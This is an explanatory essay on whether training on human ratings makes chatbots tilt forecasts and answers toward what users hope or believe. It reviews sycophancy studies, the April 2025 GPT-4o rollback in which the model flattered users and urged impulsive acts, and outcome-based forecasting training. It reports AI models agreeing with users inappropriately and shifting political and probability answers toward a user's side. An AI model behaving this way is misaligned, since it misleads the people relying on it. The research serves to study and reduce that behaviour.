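Suppose people ask only, "What are A's chances?" A's supporters prefer the answer "55%" to the answer "35%" in 55% of comparisons, while B's supporters do so in 45%. With equal numbers of each, raters choose the two answers equally often and the reward gap is zero. If 60% of the raters support A, they choose the higher number 51% of the time. The reward gap is only 0.04, but with β = 0.1, training still multiplies the odds of the model giving the higher number by 1.5.

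When the questions reveal who is asking, the reward model can give 55% an extra 0.20 for A's canvassers and 35% an extra 0.20 for B's. Averaged over all users, the chatbot would favor neither candidate, but each user would still have 7.4 times the odds of getting a welcome answer. (A stored user profile can reveal the user's side just as well as the question can.)

It may therefore matter whether the person who asks a question also rates the answer. The raters' hopes cancel out again if an A supporter's question goes to a random rater, who is as likely to support B as A, but not if the A supporter rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings by the people who wrote the questions produces more sycophantic models, but they didn't test this. Independent raters may not solve the problem completely, since a rater who doesn't care about A might still choose the answer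 that seems more supportive of a hopeful volunteer.

### What preference data contain

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that raters tend to choose answers that match the user's views, which did much to establish the idea that human ratings teach chatbots to agree with people. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice, holding the others equal. A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, so a 55% preference is realistic for the worked example. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

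The paper also compared answers to users who had stated a popular misconception. The reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. For the most difficult misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. It scored agreement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. An honest forecast may therefore need a good explanation to score as well as a flattering one.

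Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether raters rewarded agreement when the user didn't deserve it. They studied three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena, in which ordinary users voted between answers on a public website.
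- Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers.

An AI grader judged how valid the users' claims were and rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
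| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Many pairs were tied. When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures don't measure the agreement bonus, because the more agreeable answer may also have been better. The gaps were often largest where the user deserved agreement, as the next table shows for several kinds of claim.

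| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For invalid moral claims, voters in Chatbot Arena strongly favored agreeable answers, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable ones. But when users in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim and seemed open to disagreement, voters slightly favored correction (a gap of −3.5).

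None of these datasets separates forecasts from other claims. "A is going to win" would probably count as a contested or unsupported factual claim, so the second row of the table may be the most relevant. It shows a moderate preference for agreement in two datasets and almost none in the third. But these ratings come from conversations about many subjects, and the grader measured agreement with what users claimed rather than with what they hoped.

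Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter users. They report that chosen answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user inappropriately. The difference was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

These small numbers slightly understate the problem, because in at least 80% of pairs either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, and such pairs can't teach a reward model whether raters prefer inappropriate agreement. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, it won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena. Only Community Alignment had a roughly even result. In the worked example, a 55% win rate is enough to multiply the odds by 7.4, though the answers in these pairs, too, may have differed in other ways.

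Raters also had a good reason to prefer agreeable answers, because some of the disagreeable ones were wrong. In all three datasets, chosen answers were less likely than rejected ones to challenge a user unfairly. But if most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement even with users who are wrong, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn.

The results also depend on an AI's judgment of what counts as agreement. Two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction in all three datasets, but the three graders often differed on which of two answers agreed more (kappa between .29 and .41). The overall preference for agreement is therefore more certain than the figures for particular kinds of claim.

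### How much training adds

A chatbot's sycophancy can come mainly from sources other than biased preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models, making nine comparisons in all. The models' developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers, before any preference training. Preference training increased it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

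In the test most relevant to politics, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology the model supports. The table shows how often each model sided with the user. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Before preference training | After | Odds of agreement multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 1.0 |
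| OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | 1.2 |
| Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | 2.1 |

All three multipliers are well below 7.4, so either these models' preference data rewarded agreement less than in the worked example, or the training was gentler. OLMo 3's agreement rate then rose much further, to 93.5%, by the end of a later training stage. Human ratings can hardly explain that increase, because that stage rewarded checkable answers.

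On another test, in which users disputed a correct answer, preference training made two of the three models less likely to give in. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had also found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with its reward model, but the model was already sycophantic when that training began.

When preference training makes a model more sycophantic, the raters may not be the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the choice of "teacher" model used to generate the preference data can lead to sycophantic agreement even when the data are neutral.

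These findings weaken the argument's fourth premise, that training passes the raters' bias on to the model, but they don't refute it. Results from three small models can't be generalized to every developer's ratings, and ratings from a commercial chatbot's own users may reward agreement more. The tests also measured whether a model took the user's side, so they could have missed a smaller effect, such as a shift in a stated probability from 35% to 40%.

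The clearest experimental evidence that training passes on and increases a judge's bias comes from AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. For each value, they had an AI write one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. They then trained copies of a small language model on an AI judge's scores. After 10 steps, models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained to emphasize the opposites. The gap grew to 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000, when the average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%.

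The experiment shows that a judge can pass a preference for agreement to a trained model even when no instruction mentions sycophancy, and that the effect grows with more training. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the values to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a commercial chatbot becoming more sycophantic after its developer changed how it used ratings. According to OpenAI, it was clear within two days of the full release that the model was behaving badly by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night to limit the harm, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

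In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on May 2, it added that it had introduced the new signal from users' clicks alongside changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

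A new signal could change which answer scores higher by taking weight from the main signal. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.30 higher than an agreeable one on the main signal, while the agreeable answer scores 0.50 higher on users' clicks. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on clicks, the candid answer leads by 0.14 (0.24 − 0.10). With 60% and 40%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.02 (0.20 − 0.18), even though the users are no more biased than before and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

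OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. A trial of election forecasts would have the same weakness if it ended before the vote, because a chatbot that told every user their candidate was likely to win might score very well.

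The episode is still limited evidence about ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the clicks. But the case is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the people who clicked had usually asked the question themselves.

### Users whose wishes and beliefs conflict

A chatbot trained partly to be accurate and partly to please its users may distort its answers more for some users than for others. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) is a theoretical paper about an AI adviser that knows more than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. This gives the adviser an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe. In their model, the distortion does the most harm when a user's wishes and prior beliefs diverge.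 It does less harm when they coincide, even though people usually worry most about echo chambers, in which a chatbot tells confident partisans what they already think.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the evidence gives A a 35% chance of winning, and three supporters would all like to believe the chance is 55%. Each will end up halfway between their prior belief and what the adviser tells them. The adviser gives equal weight to accuracy and to pleasing the supporter, so it aims to leave each of them believing 45%, which is halfway between 35% and 55%.

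| Supporter's prior belief | What the adviser says | What the supporter ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 45% |
| 35% | 55% | 45% |
| 20% | 70% | 45% |

The first supporter already believes what they want to believe. The adviser would have to lower that belief to make it more accurate but keep it high to please them, so the two aims cancel out and the adviser gives the honest number. The second supporter's belief is already accurate, so only the aim of pleasing them affects the answer. The third supporter is too pessimistic, so both aims push the answer up, and it ends up higher than even the supporter wants to believe.

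Egorov describes the risk similarly in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), a Kellogg School of Management article on the research. He expects extreme messages when people are torn between what they think is right and what they would prefer to be right, especially if they are unsure of the truth.

Users who know that the adviser tilts its answers can partly protect themselves. If a chatbot always adds 20 points to A's chances, a user who knows this can subtract them and recover the original estimate. But if it says 55% whenever the evidence supports anything between 30% and 50%, the user can't tell where in that range the original estimate was. In Egorov and Sonin's model, sophisticated users filter out the predictable part of the tilt but still learn less, because the adviser's answers respond less to the facts. Naive users mistake the tilt for information, and their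 beliefs move further apart. Better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's initial leaning. But the paper concludes that a sycophantic conversation doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision, because the chatbot may still mention enough facts and counterarguments to help.

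Egorov and Sonin assume that the adviser wants to please people, so their model isn't evidence that training on ratings produces such an adviser. The model's practical importance also depends on how many users hope for an outcome but doubt it will happen. About nine in ten partisans expect their candidate to win, so the worst distortion would affect a small minority of voters, unless the doubtful ones are much more likely to ask. Egorov thinks they are "probably most likely to reach out to AI". That seems even more plausible for patients, who may ask about a prognosis because they hope to recover and fear that they won't.

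## Whether AI answers lean toward what the user hopes or believes

Researchers can test the argument's last premise without knowing how a model was trained. They give the model the same question from users with different hopes or beliefs and see whether its answer changes. It usually does, though the size of the change varies greatly. Most of these tests use questions about policy or settled facts, and only a few require the model to give a probability.

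### ChatGPT before the midterms

In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the results for 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. ChatGPT has a memory feature that lets it use a user's earlier conversations. Each participant asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

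Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT, which could only have gotten it from earlier conversations. Two AI judges from different companies then scored each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The judges weren't told which answers had used memory.

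With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05), or less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. A few moved much further. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for, the answer's score went from 0 with memory off to −3 with it on, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Such outright recommendations appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

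The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The design is strong, though, because it compares answers to the same person and changes only the memory setting. It may understate the effect, since a chatbot can often access a user's name and rough location with memory off.

The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news, but not who would win. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone did not differ substantially. A chatbot could emphasize different things to each side and still give both the same 35% chance that candidate A wins.

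What an AI emphasizes can still change the user's own forecast. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence. When it used random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When it chose sequences that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2", 8.4% did. People did no better with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which sequences to choose (5.9%).

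The sequences chosen to fit people's guesses were all genuine examples of the rule, but they misled people who took them for a fair sample. A supporter of A who asks for news of the race and hears only about the encouraging polls could be misled in much the same way.

### When users reveal who they are

Answers change far more when users state their politics outright. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six leading models several sets of political survey questions, sometimes adding a sentence about who was asking. On the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, they checked which party's supporters each model answered more like. For 30 of the most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

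| How the user introduced themselves | Answers closer to Democrats' | Models named the Democratic answer as the one the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The models' answers shifted much more for users who identified as Republicans than for those who identified as Democrats, partly because the answers were already close to Democrats' when users gave no identity. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that even a bare survey question implies a particular kind of user. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic.

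The added sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A model might take this as a request to answer in the role of a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it can't explain all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right. But role-playing alone could produce that pattern. If every model played the same Republican role, they would all end up in roughly the same place, so those that started furthest left would move the most. The models' guesses about what the user wanted are better evidence, though a model's account of its own answers can be wrong.

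A stored profile of the user can also increase agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak reward for undeserved agreement in preference data, also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement with an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone did not explain the increase.

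The rate rose for all 14 models, by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding separated the profile from the message, the average rise over the rate with no added context fell to 2.42 points. The experiment shows how sensitive models can be to a profile, but not how often real users get worse answers, because real profiles may be incomplete and most real messages aren't designed to trick the model.

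*The Price of Agreement* (2026) reports a similar pattern in financial tasks. Models lost little accuracy when users disputed a correct answer, but lost much more when personal information about the user pointed to a different answer.

### Shifts in stated probabilities

A change in a probability is harder to judge than a change in a political opinion, because a sensible forecaster might learn from the user. If a user says "I believe A will win" and the chatbot raises its estimate from 35% to 45%, it may be flattering the user or treating the user's view as evidence.

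Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two by asking for the same probability in three ways. The model gets no opinion, the opinion of a third party ("Maria believes A will win"), or the user's own opinion ("I believe A will win"). Maria's view should be worth about as much as evidence as the user's, so any further shift when the opinion is the user's own counts as sycophancy:

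shift due to the user = log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))]

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 35% when the prompt contains no opinion, 40% when it contains Maria's opinion and 45% when it contains the user's. The rise from 35% to 40% is a response to hearing any opinion. Only the rise from 40% to 45% counts as sycophancy, and the formula gives it a value of 0.20 (using natural logarithms). Because the formula uses odds, a rise from 1% to 2% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%, which reflects the bigger change of view.

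Atwell and colleagues gave models three tasks. In the forecasting task, models read part of a negotiation or an argument and predicted how it would end. In the other two, they judged whether an action was moral and whether it would be acceptable in a given country. The table shows the combined results for six models. Its last column shows what a 35% forecast would become after the shift due to the user.

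| Model | Shift due to a third party's opinion | Further shift due to the user | 35% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 37% |

Every model shifted its answers more for the user than for the third party, and all six differences were statistically significant. Their size is less certain, since the figure for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35 when the researchers asked each question five times instead of once. The largest shifts came from very small models that few people would consult about an election.

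Most of the shift in GPT-4o mini's answers was a response to hearing an opinion, regardless of whose it was. A test without the third party, Maria, would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. But the comparison with Maria can undercount sycophancy, because mentioning only her view may hint that the user shares it. Part of the response to her view would then be sycophancy too.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether a user's opinion made the models' probabilities less consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives candidate A a 35% chance of winning, and estimates that a good new poll has a 60% chance of appearing if A is going to win and a 30% chance if A is going to lose. By Bayes' rule, it should give A a 52% chance once the poll appears. If it gives 58% instead, and 63% to a user who believes A will win, the user's opinion has increased the error. If it gives 45%, and 50%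 to that user, the opinion has reduced the error by accident. In the experiment, sycophancy generally increased the error of models that had overreacted to the evidence and reduced the error of those that had underreacted.

In *BASIL*, the user states a belief about a conversation, a moral question or a custom. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems game their instructions, includes seven real questions that are closer to the forecasts people ask about, such as the chance that a treatment to halt Alzheimer's disease wins approval by 2040. The model answers each question first with no information about the user, then for a user who believes the event will happen, and then for one who doubts it.

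*CheatBench* uses these seven questions because models' answers to them had already moved in both directions in earlier trials. The results show that a stated belief can shift a medical or technological forecast, but not how often it does. The invented users also say they work in the field, so a model has some reason to take their beliefs into account.

### A control for the two-supporter test

A chatbot that tries to please supporters of both sides will give the two sides chances of winning that add up to more than 100%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) shows that the total can also exceed 100% when the user has no stated stake in the outcome, so a test for this needs a control. It had 16 models estimate the chance of a good outcome, such as somebody passing an exam, and separately the chance that it wouldn't happen. For 14 models, the two estimates added up to more than 100% on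 average, and for GPT-5.4 the total was 110%.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret probabilities of success and failure that total more than 100% as optimism, which is doubtful. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45%, for a total of 115%, has probably just overstated whichever outcome it was asked about. A model that always gave success 70% and failure 30% would look unbiased by this measure even if it were far too hopeful.

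A chatbot that gives A a 55% chance of winning when A's supporters ask, and B a 55% chance when B's supporters ask, might give the same answers to people who don't care who wins. To measure the effect of the user's side, a researcher should ask both questions again without mentioning a side and see whether the total falls below 110%.

### Users who hope for a particular outcome

No published study seems to have varied which candidate a user hopes will win and recorded the probability a chatbot then gives. Such a study would have been hard to run until recently. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reports that many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers had to infer predictions from answers to exit-poll questions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which asked models for the candidates' favorability ratings, found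 that Claude 3 Haiku refused to give Harris's rating but gave Trump's. Refusals now seem to be less of an obstacle, given the ten chatbots that all predicted the outcome of the 2026 midterms.

In the best test involving a hoped-for economic outcome, AI models did not lean toward what users hoped. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), Powdthavee had seven models advise invented investors in 3,360 conversations. Some investors asked neutrally for an honest assessment, while others were already enthusiastic. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' warnings about fraudulent schemes averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. Powdthavee had predicted that enthusiasm would weaken the warnings.

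None of the models endorsed a fraudulent scheme in their first answer, while 13–14% of human participants in the same advisory role did.

Some models softened their warnings when investors pressed them in a second message. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on average, while those of Claude and Gemini grew slightly stronger. Every investor applied pressure at that stage, so there was no neutral second message for comparison.

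These results are reassuring about fraud, but fraud is unusually easy to recognize. A promise of 40% annual returns with no volatility is almost certainly false, and developers train models to warn people about serious harm. But if candidate A has a 35% chance of winning an election, a forecast of 45% would not look absurd. Powdthavee likewise suggests that models resist users when the signs of harm are clear but may be more accommodating when they are not.

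### Training a model to be warm

A kind answer can give the same number as a blunt one, but training a chatbot to be kind may still change its forecasts, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

Researchers rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

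Training alone did not cause the warm models' additional errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

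Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with known answers, so their study can't show that a warm model would tell a frightened patient 40% instead of 20%. But the finding about sadness is worrying, because people who ask about a prognosis are often sad. The study also matters for the argument about ratings, because it made models more sycophantic without using anyone's ratings, by training them on examples of a friendly style.

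### When a user's opinion is evidence

A chatbot should sometimes change its forecast because of what a user says. If a campaign volunteer reports that half of candidate A's supporters on their street have switched sides, the chatbot has useful new evidence. A user who says only "I think A will win" gives it much less evidence, because about nine in ten partisans expect their candidate to win.

Suppose 92% of A's supporters say they expect to win in races that A goes on to win, and 86% do in races that A goes on to lose. Hearing one supporter say this should then multiply the odds of A winning by 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which raises a 35% forecast to about 37%. Raising it to 55% would be justified only if supporters were 2.3 times as likely to say they expect to win before a win as before a loss.

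*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that sycophancy about facts is largely a case of giving too much weight to claims in the prompt as evidence. The researchers gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models often adopted the wrong answer no matter who made the claim. They followed the user more often than an unknown third party, as in *BASIL*, but followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than either. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

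The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, which suggests that the models were not adjusting their answers to please the reader. Human ratings could still be a cause, because a model trained on them might have learned to give users' claims too much weight and kept doing so even when told that the user would not see the answer. Both versions of the instructions also said that only factual correctness counted, which may itself have discouraged flattery.

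Making a model less sycophantic can make it stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, but even when they came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A forecasting model that ignored its users' opinions would be no better if it also ignored new polls.

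A change in a chatbot's forecast is easier to interpret when the user has stated a hope rather than a belief. Candidate A's supporters want A to win whatever the polls show, so "I hope A wins" is almost no evidence about the race, and a 35% forecast should stay at 35%. Researchers could adapt *BASIL* to compare "Maria hopes A wins" with "I hope A wins". If the forecast rose only when the hope was the user's, the rise would be hard to justify as a response to evidence.

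### Tracing a lean back to the raters

Even a clear shift toward users' hopes would not show that biased ratings caused it. A model's original training text contains many conversations in which people agree with each other, and its developers' example answers may be agreeable too. A user profile or a badly worded question can also make a model's answers lean this way, even if its raters were fair.

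Comparing models before and after their later training narrows the possibilities only slightly. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, this training raised the total of the two probabilities in all four Llama models they compared and lowered it in all five Qwen models. The training included much besides human ratings, so we can't tell from the study which part was responsible.

A direct test would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy on forecast ratings from people who cared about the outcome, and the other on ratings of the same forecasts from people who didn't. They would then ask both copies how likely A is to beat B, telling them that the user hopes for A, hopes for B or has no preference. If only the first copy shifted its estimate toward the user's hopes, the raters' own hopes would be the likely cause.

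## Rewarding forecasts after the outcome is known

A developer who worries that raters' hopes will skew their ratings can use an *outcome-based reward* instead. The developer waits for the question to resolve and computes the reward from what happened. If a chatbot gives candidate A a 35% chance and A loses, the forecast scores well, even if it disappointed A's supporters.

Waiting for elections would make training very slow, so developers use past events that are not in the model's training data.

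### Training on a future that has already happened

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it has no information about later events. In December, a developer can take a model whose text ends in March and train it on an election held in June. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer collects questions that resolved after the model's training text ends, along with their outcomes.
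2. For each question, the developer picks a date before resolution and gives the model only news published by then.
3. The model makes several forecasts for the same question, such as 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%.
4. A program scores each forecast against the outcome.
5. The training algorithm makes the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts more likely, and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

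If A lost, these four forecasts have Brier scores of 0.09, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.36, which average 0.21. Training would therefore favor the reasoning that led to the 30% and 35% forecasts.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model this way. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, they chose a random forecast date and supplied headlines from before it. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led it to memorize their outcomes. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions written by a language model from sources such as news articles.

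On 1,265 later questions, the original model had an average Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better). The trained model, combining seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190, and OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202. The bettors' market price was still much more accurate, at 0.151.

When there are thousands of questions, another AI usually decides what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a separate model, the "resolver", which reads later news and determines whether the event took place. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so they can't bias its decision. An AI judge that compared two forecasts before the election would only be another rater.

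Training the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on a test of 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The improvement is large partly because Qwen3-32B started out barely better than answering 50% every time.

Prediction markets supply few questions, and most are yes-or-no. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The trained model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. When the only reward was a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding a bonus for correct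 answers cut this to about 4%. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, matched much larger models on questions from later months.

The forecasting company Mantic started with a stronger model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the company trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", with a reward based on the Brier score. Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

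This test may be flawed because some of the training questions, which ran until December 2025, came after the tournament and might have taught the model a little about how that period turned out. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out in their 2025 study by starting the test after the last training question had resolved.

More recent experiments also train the model to do its own research. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to search the web for evidence on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it attempted 2.25 searches per forecast, down from 3.8.

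Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model search a dated news archive and forecast each of 1,028 events, usually on several dates before the event resolved. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the researchers used a Brier score that adds up the errors for every answer, with lower scores being better. Giving all the answers equal chances would score 0.771. The untrained model scored 0.731, the trained model 0.626, and a model trained on only one date per event 0.668. The betting crowd did better than all three.

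They also checked where the improvement came from by giving the articles each model had found to the same set of AI readers. Articles found by the trained model improved the readers' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It had mostly learned to turn evidence into a probability, and had become only slightly better at finding evidence. A chatbot can flatter A's supporters by looking up encouraging polls or by giving them too much weight, and an outcome-based reward penalizes both if they make the forecast worse.

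### Whether this would stop flattery

None of these experiments gave the model any information about which outcome the user wanted, so although they show that outcome-based training improves accuracy, they don't show whether it stops a model from skewing its forecasts toward that outcome.

In principle, rewarding forecasts after the outcome is known should discourage a chatbot from telling supporters what they want to hear. If candidate A has a 35% chance of winning and the chatbot tells A's supporters 55%, its average score over many such races will be worse, and training will push the number back down.

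But this works only if some training questions come from users who reveal which side they support. If every question is an anonymous "Will A win?", the chatbot has no one to flatter during training and never loses reward for flattery. It could become an excellent forecaster and still add 20 percentage points to A's chances when a user mentions canvassing for A.

A developer could fix this by adding an invented user to each training question and choosing at random, with equal odds, whether that user hopes for A or B. These hopes would contain no information about the result, so adjusting forecasts to match them would make the model less accurate on average. This would be easy to try, since the questions and outcomes already exist.

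The order of training also matters. If a developer trains a chatbot first on outcomes and then on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the second stage could bring back the flattery.

### How little one outcome tells

Outcomes are very noisy, but they aren't biased in a consistent direction, as raters can be. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 60%, and one forecast puts it at 60% while another puts it at 80%.

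| Forecast | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if A loses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

As in the earlier comparison of 70% and 90% forecasts, the exaggerated forecast scores better on most questions, here 60% of them. But it scores only 0.12 better on those and 0.28 worse on the rest, so the correct forecast scores 0.04 better on average.

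Training therefore has to account for how much better the winning forecast scored. If a developer used the outcome only to record which forecast did better, and treated that as a rater's choice, the 80% forecast would win 60% of the comparisons and the reward model would learn to give it a higher reward. Training on the scores avoids this because the frequent small pushes toward 80% add up to less than the rarer large pushes toward 60%.

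Telling these two forecasters apart takes about 100 questions. The gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.196. Over *n* questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.196/√*n*. For the expected gap of 0.04 to be two standard errors from zero, √*n* must be 9.8, so *n* is 96.

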